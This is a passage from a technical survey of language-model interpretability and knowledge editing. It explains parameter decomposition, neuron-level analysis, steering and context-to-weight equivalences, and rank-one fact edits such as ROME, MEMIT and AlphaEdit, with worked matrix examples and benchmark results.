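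As the copying matrix shows, this equation alone has many solutions. The method looks for one in which as few parts as possible matter on any one input. A second network predicts each part's causal importance, g, for each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). The researchers then multiply each part by a number m between g and 1 and check that the model's predictions stay the same. A part with g = 1 therefore stays unchanged, while a part with g = 0 can be set to any strength from zero to full.

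The model should give the same output for every allowed combination of the unimportant parts' strengths. Testing only what happens when they are all switched off together isn't enough. Suppose one part raises the score for "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so this test would wrongly mark both as unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the answer.

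There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers sample some at random and use an optimizer to search for the one that damages the output most. This adversarial search gives adversarial parameter decomposition its name. It also discourages feature splitting, because narrow parts created for particular texts would spoil the output when the search turned them on for other texts. When the researchers allowed eight times as many parts, the number in use didn't rise.

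They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. The method split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into parts, about 10,000 of which were ever used. On average, 205 mattered at any one token. Many have a recognisable role. In one attention layer, for example, a part of the query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and a part of the key matrix responds to "it". Together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". Most of the attention parts they examined were spread over several heads, so someone studying one head at a time could miss them.

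The explanation is still incomplete. The model's original loss, a measure of its prediction errors, was 2.71. With only the most important parts switched on, the loss rose to 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% of its training. With random strengths for the unimportant parts, the loss matched the original model's after 27% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the two models differ so much in size.

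The adversarial search also finds damaging combinations if it runs for long enough. On a standard scale where 0 means identical, the difference from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every attack, but that doesn't settle how much robustness is enough. Their detailed examples involve pronouns, brackets and emoticons, so they haven't shown that the method can isolate a fact such as the capital of France.

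### Tying weights to activation features

A method from September 2026 uses activations to decide how to split the weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that each part of a matrix should correspond to a concept that the part reads from the hidden states or writes into them. Ideally, they would remove each feature in turn and see which parts its removal affects. With 36,864 features and the same number of parts, that would take more than a billion tests at each training step.

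Instead, they train one set of features to do two jobs. As in a sparse autoencoder, the active features have to reconstruct the hidden state. Each feature also acts as a switch for one part of the weight matrix, and the parts that are on have to reproduce the matrix's output:

Wx ≈ the sum of u(v · x) over the parts whose feature is active

This checks the result directly at the matrix, whereas adversarial decomposition has to pass its training signal back from the model's final predictions. Cao and colleagues believe this difference is why their method works better in deep models.

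They tested the method on one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The table compares the method with adversarial decomposition and with a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their method.

| Test and model | New method | Transcoder | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Odd one out, Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
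| Odd one out, Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Matching meaning, GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Matching meaning, Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Matching meaning, Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Targeted edit, GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Targeted edit, Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Targeted edit, Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

In the odd-one-out test, a language model sees four texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to find the exception. Guessing scores 0.2. The matching test takes the feature that a part affects most, from a separately trained sparse autoencoder, and compares the texts that activate the part with the texts that activate that feature. The chance score is 0. For the targeted edits, the researchers removed the parts that most affected one feature. A score above 1 means the change was more concentrated on that feature than after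 removing random parts.

Adversarial decomposition did poorly on the two larger models, but the new method beat the transcoder only on some tests. Even its best result, the edit on Qwen, needs careful interpretation, because the two methods scored almost the same, 0.053 and 0.050, before the comparison with random edits. Most of the difference between their scores after it, 6.7 and 2.5, comes from how badly the random edits did.

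The new method also lacks some of the advantages of a weight tool. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts sum to the original matrix and that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. The method therefore describes only what the matrix does with the activations seen in training, and this description may not hold for unusual inputs.

Its advantage is that it can connect weights to concepts. In a version that covered all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, one part of a middle MLP layer responded to NBC, ABC and Fox and fed strongly into another part that wrote features for news in general. This association is closer to the stored knowledge described in earlier sections than a rule about "it is", though it is not a complete fact.

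### Models with very few weights

Another approach is to train a model so that its weights are easier to read. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which about 99% of the weights are zero. The remaining weights form small circuits that people can follow.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights have a simple role. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to identify such tokens. They then restored the weight only at the tokens the program picked out. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it at those tokens leaves an increase of 0.002, the program has recovered 80% of the effect. A program passed if restoring the weight at its tokens recovered at least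 75% of the effect and restoring it at all other tokens recovered at most 25%.

On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in a model trained on code and 9.6% in a model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description. The method also can't explain a model that already exists, so it can't help someone audit a commercial system.

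### Single neurons reconsidered

Researchers turned to dictionaries and decompositions largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in Inception v1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Goodfire researcher Cammarata, argued that the field had misread such cases. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, this neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in an open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

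There was already some evidence for this view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a computation through MLP neurons takes no more units than tracing it through sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata's colleagues then published detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would respond strongly to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

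*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A complete explanation of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

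Some of the disagreement arises because a neuron's "one job" can mean either what activates it or what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) separates the two. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output has a single meaning even though its inputs are unrelated. In the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

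Being able to read a model's neurons doesn't guarantee that a fact can be found in one of them and changed there. Switching off the "John" neuron could affect both the program and the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. By contrast, Yona and colleagues could suppress most of what a model recalled about Barack Obama with one neuron, but their results were clearest for very famous people.

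Critics think the larger conclusion is premature. Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, Newsroom America reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of what happens inside leading models at under 0.01%. The November measurements support a more modest claim, that it is worth trying neurons before training a dictionary. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

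### Matching the tool to the question

Activation tools are the natural place to start for a question about one text, such as where the model represents the key as being. The Jacobian lens takes little enough compute to run at every token and can suggest what to look for, which a probe or a patching experiment can then test. A natural language autoencoder can produce ideas that nobody had thought to test, but the details of its descriptions also need checking. Questions about what the model would do with other inputs require weight tools, which so far give complete accounts only of small models.

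The laboratories have drawn different conclusions from this. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted from fully decomposing models towards work that can help with safety within 18 months, including monitoring hidden states for reasoning that models don't write out. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will dominate. He expects researchers to use one kind of tool for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention, and he considers MLP layers fairly easy to study already.

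| Tool | Question it answers | Largest tested scale | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Which learned features are active in this hidden state? | One layer of GPT-4 | Training a dictionary for each layer, then labelling it | Concepts missing from the dictionary |
| Jacobian lens | Which words is this hidden state likely to lead to? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Low; about an hour on eight GPUs for a rough version on a 397-billion-weight model | Information the model isn't ready to put into words; most concepts longer than one token |
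| Natural language autoencoder | What might this hidden state be about, in sentences? | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview | Training two copies of the model, then writing a text for each hidden state | False details that reconstruction scores don't reveal |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | Which parts of the weights does the model need on this input? | All layers of a 67-million-weight model | Training thousands of parts through the whole model | Large models; damaging combinations that the search missed |
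| Activation-based parameter decomposition | Which concepts does this part of a matrix read or write? | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B; all layers of GPT-2 small | Two billion tokens of training for each tested matrix | Inputs unlike the training text |
| Weight-sparse training | When does this single weight matter? | Small models of code and simple stories | Training a new model | Every model that already exists |
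| Single neurons | What activates this neuron, and what does it add? | Detailed tests on a 35-billion-weight model | No extra training, but many descriptions to write and check | Facts spread over many neurons; computations in attention |

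## Changing what a model represents while it runs

A developer who wants a model to write about Anita as a lawyer can say in the prompt that she is one, add a vector to the hidden state at her name, or steer the model by adding the same vector at many tokens. All three methods change the model's hidden states but not its weights, so their effects last only as long as those states do.

### Stating the fact in the prompt

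If the prompt includes "Anita is a lawyer", later tokens can attend to that sentence for as long as it stays in the context.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights use a rule that exists only in the prompt. The examples in the prompt labelled complaints "bar" and pleasant sentences "foo". At each label's token, the attention value encodes the label, and the attention key encodes the kind of sentence before it. When the model reads a new complaint, attention heads in later layers find the matching keys and copy the label "bar". Gao and Gao tested this in Qwen3-4B by taking the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from a prompt with the labels swapped, and copying only those values into the model's run on the original prompt. This produced 86% of the effect of swapping the labels in the prompt itself.

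The usual failure is that the model ignores the prompt. In Gao and Gao's experiments, the heads that retrieve labels attended to the start of the prompt unless some label had appeared at least twice, so the model favoured neither label. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) tested whether GPT-J could choose a person's occupation from 28 options, given a sentence from their biography. It chose correctly 55% of the time with the sentence and 5% without it. When the prompt contradicted a fact from training, GPT-J favoured the prompt's version 80.2% of the time. Newer models follow such statements more reliably, and several that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always did.

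### Adding a fact to one name

Hernandez and colleagues introduced a method called REMEDI that inserts a fact directly into the hidden state at a name. To make a model write about John as an oboist, it takes three steps:

1. Run a sentence containing "plays the oboe" through the model and average the hidden states at those words.
2. Multiply the average by a trained matrix R and add the result, with a trained vector b, to the hidden state at "John".
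3. Put the new vector in place of the old one at a single layer, and let the model continue.

new h = h(John) + R h(plays the oboe) + b

R and b are trained on 5,000 examples while the model's own weights stay frozen. For the prompt "John went to work at", training raises the probability of "the concert hall". When the new fact replaces an old one, training also lowers the probability of the old answer. A penalty discourages changes to the words between the name and the answer.

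In the biography test, REMEDI raised GPT-J's accuracy from 55% to 71% using only the sentence already in the prompt. When the sentence was removed from the prompt and inserted through REMEDI instead, accuracy was 66%. The next table compares methods for replacing facts that GPT-J had learned in training, including ROME, a weight-editing method from Meng's group. The last column shows how closely the model's description of the subject resembles its original one.

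| Method | New fact preferred | Similar subjects unaffected | Resemblance to original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stated in the prompt | 80.2% | 100% | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2% | 100% | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100% | 79.1% | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 10.6% | 28.6 |

REMEDI gets a perfect score for similar subjects because it changes only the representation of the name it is applied to. It typically fails by changing too much about that subject. After REMEDI changed Leonhard Euler's field from mathematics to opera, GPT-J wrote that Euler was a composer born in Venice.

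Some side effects are desirable. For example, an olive made of metal should also be shiny. When Hernandez and colleagues added features to common nouns, the probability of related features rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points when they stated the new feature in the prompt instead. The probability of the nouns' original features changed by only 0.5 points on average, because larger rises and falls mostly cancelled out.

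The best layer for an edit depended on what the model had already learned. Replacing a learned fact worked best at layer 1, while for unfamiliar people the researchers used layer 12. This fits the account of recall in which early MLP layers add associations to a name, because an edit at a later layer conflicts with associations those layers have already added.

An edit at "John" changes the keys and values that later layers compute there, so it can affect the rest of the text. If the name appears again, the model computes a new hidden state for it, which reflects the edit only if attention carries the change forward. In a new conversation, the edit is gone unless the software applies it again.

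REMEDI requires training examples and access to hidden states, and Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that most of their test prompts already worked in GPT-4 without it. The method is now more interesting as evidence about how models represent facts. The researchers trained it only on prompts without background text, yet it also improved answers when the text was present, so facts from the prompt and facts from training seem to share some of their format. The overlap is only partial, because when the researchers used the same vectors to predict whether GPT-J would ignore its prompt, the correlation with its actual errors was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect.

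### Steering

To steer a model, a developer usually runs it on pairs of prompts with and without some instruction, averages the differences between their hidden states, and adds the resulting vector to the hidden states while the model processes other text. The vector affects every token where it is added, and the effect stops when the developer stops adding it.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, showed that this average is the single vector with the smallest total squared error across the examples. That vector can still fit individual examples poorly. For instance, if one question needs the shift (2, 0) and another needs (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which is wrong for both. Steering therefore works best when the change needed is similar for every input, as with the direction Minder and colleagues found for following or ignoring the text. Changing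 one fact requires a vector specific to that fact, as in the experiment that replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby".

Steering can also produce the intended answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a tiny network that copies its input x:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number

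Only the third number carries the input to the output. Suppose x is 3 and a researcher patches in a value from a run where x is 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The hidden state changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch turns part of the difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in the second, which is normally zero. It therefore seems to have found where the network represents x, even though it didn't change the third number.

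Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, in sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so the problem doesn't affect every patch. These checks are worth running before concluding that a successful steering vector shows where a model represents something.

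### Writing context as a weight change

Mathematically, the effect of context on one token is equivalent to a change in the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived this for a transformer block, which consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Suppose the MLP layer receives the vector a when the model reads a question alone, and a′ when context comes first. If W is the layer's first weight matrix, the aim is to find a change D that gives the same result without the context:

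(W + D)a = Wa′

D therefore has to turn a into W(a′ − a). This matrix does so:

D = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying D by a produces aᵀa, which equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. Every row of D is a multiple of aᵀ, so D has rank one. Other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues proved that D has the smallest sum of squared entries.

For example, take W = (2 0; 0 3), a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). The context has added (0, 1), which W turns into (0, 3), so

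D = (0 0; 3 0)

W + D = (2 0; 3 3)

The changed matrix turns a into (2, 3), the same result that W gives for a′.

This makes the MLP layer compute the same thing, but the residual stream also carries the vector a past the layer and adds it to the output. With context, it would add a′ instead. Dherin and colleagues correct this by adding a′ − a, here (0, 1), to the layer's final bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds to its output. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, pointed out that an early version of the derivation left part of the residual stream out of the MLP's input. They corrected the omission and extended the result to every token and layer.

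Models such as Gemma and Llama have no bias to change. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted a set of weights in Gemma that rescale each number in the MLP's output. If a number is 0.5 before scaling and the output needs to be 1 higher in that position, its scale has to rise by 2. This fails if the number before scaling is zero, and the method can be unstable at low numerical precision. In tests on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights, the changed models without the prompt closely matched the originals with it, but the researchers had to recompute the weights for every new token.

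D has to be recomputed because it fits only one question. Suppose a second question gives the input (0, 1) without context and (1, 1) with it. The right result is again (2, 3), but W + D gives (0, 3), which is the result without context. Adding another change, (0 2; 0 0), fixes this question without affecting the first. Suppose a third question gives (1, 1) with or without context. Its result should also be (2, 3), but the matrix with both changes gives (4, 6). No fixed matrix can give the right result for all three questions, because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two inputs without context, so its result has to be the sum of their results.

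The equivalence therefore doesn't make context and weights the same thing. The model never computes D, and a researcher can calculate it only after running the model on the context to get a′. The formula also holds for an untrained network, so it can't by itself show that a model has learned anything from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues report separate evidence of learning in small transformers trained on linear regression, where the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as actual training steps.

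Mazzawi and colleagues looked for one fixed weight change that works reasonably well for many queries. With Gemma 3 1B, such a change fully replaced the instruction to add or multiply a list of numbers. On naming a country's capital, accuracy fell from 79.0% with the instruction to 47.6% with the weight change. The model also learned an invented dictionary of 32 entries with 91% accuracy, but it did much worse when the questions had a different format from those used to calculate the change.

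### A patch that equals a weight edit

Makelov and colleagues found a related link between patching and editing. Let x be the activations of an MLP layer's neurons and V the matrix that turns them into the layer's output. Subtracting a multiple of a direction v from x has the same effect as changing V:

V(x − (v · x)v) = (V − V v vᵀ)x

The matrix V v vᵀ has rank one, so the expression in brackets on the right is a rank-one edit of V. The two interventions have the same effect at the token where the researcher subtracts v, but the edit also affects every other token in every text. For ordinary patches, which insert a value from another run, the equivalence is only approximate.

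In GPT-2 XL, the researchers approximated many ROME edits with subtractions like this one. When they removed the part of v that V ignores, the edits almost entirely stopped working. An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, possibly because it can open a normally unused route through that layer.

### Training on the context

A developer can make information from a context last by training the model on it. In the basic method, context distillation, one copy of the model, the teacher, receives the context and a question. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and is trained to give the teacher's answers. Unlike D, the resulting weight change has to work for many questions. The student may still fail to use the context in ways that the training questions didn't cover.

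*Cartridges* (2025) trains a small key-value cache to stand in for a document and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It tries to cover more uses by having a model write varied questions about the document. Some of the model's instructions are to write questions that combine the document with outside knowledge, such as who is married to a CEO the document mentions. The cache is separate from the model, so someone can save it and load it in later conversations.

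Test-time training changes some weights while the model reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces the idea with a toy transformer that has no attention and sees only the latest token. After each token, the model updates its weights to predict that token better:

new W = W − η × gradient of the prediction error

Here η is the step size. Anything this model retains about a key mentioned ten words earlier has to be in its weights. That information lasts beyond the conversation only if the software saves the new weights instead of restoring the old ones.

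Researchers have since tried such updates in larger models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) added them to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen3 models through further training. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights from scratch. These models found a hidden passkey over 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as their training texts.

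### Cortex

In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (October 2026) presented a version of context distillation for facts, skills and behaviour. The model writes questions for which the context might be useful and answers them with the context present. A copy without the context then learns to match both the answers' probabilities and the hidden states that produced them. Training changes only the MLP layers, either by adding neurons (the structural version) or by making low-rank changes to existing matrices (the synaptic version).

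Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the context's benefit remains after they remove it:

consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) / (score with context − original score)

If a model scores 20% originally, 80% with the context and 68% after training, training recovers 48 of the 60 points the context added, so the rate is 80%. A second measure, the retention rate, compares the trained model's performance on unrelated tasks with the original model's.

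In the main test, Cortex added 50 facts to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one after another, using one new neuron per layer for each fact. The consolidation rate averaged 91.3% immediately after each fact's own edit and was 88.9% at the end, so little of what was learned was lost. The retention rate at the end was 99.8%. ROME, the best existing editing method in the comparison, had a consolidation rate of 28.5%.

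Results were worse on other tasks. On a household text game, the synaptic version gave GPT-OSS-20B all of the context's benefit but reduced its retention rate to 23%. On a customer-service benchmark, the same version scored 56.3%, below the original model's 60.3%. The context had raised the score only to 64.7%, so the consolidation rate of −92.3% exaggerates the four-point drop.

The researchers also wrote the contexts by hand and, where necessary, adapted them to each model so that they clearly helped. Ordinary conversations may contain less useful material. The 50 facts were compatible with one another, so the main test didn't show whether Cortex could update a fact it had learned, such as a key being in a chest, after the key was moved.

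### What survives a conversation

With these methods, a situation model doesn't have to vanish when the conversation ends. It usually does because of how developers run language models.

| Method | Where the information goes | What survives the conversation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | Text outside the model | The notes, from which the model has to rebuild its situation model | Deployed |
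| Context distillation | Weights | Whatever the training taught | An established training technique; research when applied to individual conversations |
| Test-time training | Weights that change during reading | The changes, if the software saves them | Research |
| *Cartridges* | A trained key-value cache | The cache, for as long as someone keeps it | Research |
| Cortex | MLP weights | Much of the benefit in most tests; changing situations remain untested | Research |

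Where the information goes also determines how easily someone can inspect or remove it. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory systems, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate text and databases outside the model as the easiest to audit and delete, and memory inside the model as the hardest. A user can read a saved note about the chest and erase it. Cortex's changes merge into the ordinary weights, so a developer can undo one only by using a record of the change or retraining the model.

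## Writing a new fact into the weights

A developer who wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris in every future conversation has to change its weights. They can calculate a small change to one or a few matrices, which takes seconds, or train the model on thousands of documents written as if the claim were true.

### The rank-one edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the method that Meng and colleagues built on causal tracing. It changes the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, W, which turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the layer's output. Here the key is the full list of activations at a token, and the value is the output. An edit takes three steps:

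1. **Find the key, k.** Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", record the activations at the name's last token, and average them.
2. **Find the value, v.** Put a trial vector in place of the layer's output at that token, and adjust it by gradient descent until the model answers "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that it still treats the Space Needle as a tower.
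3. **Change W** so that it turns k into v.

Many matrices would satisfy the third step, and ROME looks for the one that disturbs existing knowledge least. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V their values. The new matrix W′ should

minimize ‖W′K − V‖², subject to W′k = v

Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit to the old keys, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. With the extra condition, the best fit satisfies W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + akᵀ, where a is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives

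(W′ − W)C = akᵀ, so W′ = W + akᵀC⁻¹

The condition W′k = v then determines a:

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Nobody has a list of all of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### Why an edit spreads

The calculation is simplest when the old keys are uncorrelated and C is the identity matrix. Take W = (1 0; 0 1), k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), and

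W′ = (1 0; 0 1) + (−1 0; 1 0) = (0 0; 1 1)

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) doesn't overlap with k and keeps its value. But (0.6, 0.8), whose value used to be (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 1.4). The value of any other key x changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

For (0.6, 0.8) the fraction is 0.6, so a subject with this key receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle.

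C reduces the damage to the values of keys that occur often at the layer. Suppose the layer's old keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that C = (2 1; 1 1). The same edit now gives W′ = (0 1; 1 0), which leaves the value of (1, 1) unchanged. With the identity matrix in place of C, that value would have become (0, 2). However, the value of (0, 1) now changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). ROME therefore moves much of the disturbance to inputs that are rare in the Wikipedia sample, but it can't eliminate it.

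Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they wrote for the purpose. In GPT-J, the edits made the new answer more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was rephrased. For related subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before the edits. After ordinary fine-tuning, that figure was only 10.3%.

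Some side effects involve other facts about the edited subject. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. Edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs another edit before it names the Space Needle as a landmark of Paris, much as in the reversal curse.

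### Thousands of facts and protected directions

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to large batches. Their method, MEMIT, solves for all the new facts together:

W′ = W + R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the corrections v − Wk, and C₀ is C multiplied by a chosen weight. Unlike ROME, MEMIT trades off storing the new facts against preserving the old ones. In the small example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the edit goes halfway, changing (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). A higher weight would protect the old keys more and weaken the edit.

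MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The lowest layer makes a sixth of the change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits in one batch, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases and 88.6% of rephrasings, while the score on related subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME's performance had started to deteriorate by the 32nd edit, and after 10,000 edits in a row it scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level.

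Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a restriction. They collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and found the directions that those keys hardly use, called the null space. AlphaEdit multiplies each change D by a matrix P that removes everything outside these directions. If K₀ contains the protected keys, then DPK₀ = 0, so

(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀

and the protected values stay the same. A further penalty discourages changes to facts from earlier edits.

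The protection limits how an edit can change the values of other keys. If (0, 1) is protected, P is (1 0; 0 0), so the edit depends only on a key's first number and leaves the value of (0, 1) unchanged. Changing the value of (0.6, 0.8) by one unit therefore also changes the value of the unprotected key (1, 0) by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67 units.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited facts, 94.2% on rephrasings and 67.9% on related subjects. MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. The null space is approximate because Fang and colleagues also had to include directions that the keys use slightly. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that a finite sample of keys can't represent everything the model knows, so edits still alter some of the knowledge that the method should protect.

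### Scoring the answer a user would see

Most of these scores compare the probabilities of two answers, and a model can pass such a test without giving a usable reply. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers, one at a time, and then let it answer freely. Six editing methods, one of which almost never worked, succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% reported in the literature. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, and on Llama 3 8B they reached 69.1% and 64.9%.

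Two practices in earlier tests account for most of the difference. Many tests fed the model the correct answer as it went along, so a model that had to name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen was given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it had to produce "Röntgen". They also cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors after that point. When Yang and colleagues asked on which day April Fools' Day ends at noon, the edited model began correctly with "April 1st" but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model had to end its own reply.

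### Edit after edit

New facts usually arrive over time, so a developer may want to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that ROME and MEMIT first erode other facts slowly and then break the model. Yang and colleagues later made 1,000 edits one at a time. With either method, none of the three models they tested answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With a form of fine-tuning, the models answered 40.5% correctly on average, but it ruined most of their answers to unrelated questions.

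AlphaEdit lasts longer. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. By 5,000 edits, all four models they tested had fallen to 48% or 49% on the edited facts. GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan can't explain this recovery, so a fault in the test may have contributed to the earlier drop. But Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, which suggests real damage.

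The method also failed on some newer models at only 2,000 edits, scoring 49% on Phi-3 and 45% on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma rescales an MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the method's calculation, which assumes the output is added unchanged.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to growth in the edited weights and proved upper limits on that growth. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits, so it is 10,000 times as high after 10,000 edits as after one. If each edit includes a penalty for disturbing earlier ones, as AlphaEdit's does, the limit rises with the logarithm of the number of edits and is about ten times as high after 10,000. These are worst cases, but the measured weights also grew more without the penalty. With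 one edit at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits.

Their remedy gives the same matrix as solving for all the facts in one batch. In its simplest form, the rule for each new fact is

new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹

where A is the sum of C₀ and kkᵀ for every fact edited so far, including the new one. The rule takes k and v from a saved copy of the original model, and the limit on growth no longer depends on the number of edits. The match with batch editing is exact only if the edits to different layers don't affect one another.

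Qwen3-8B's weights remained stable after 10,000 single edits with this version of MEMIT, but the edits were still imprecise. The edited model gave 91.3% of the new CounterFact answers, and its MMLU score was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. However, it gave only 49% of the new answers when the prompts were rephrased, and its score for leaving other answers unchanged was 8.8%, down from an already low 11.3% after 1,000 edits.

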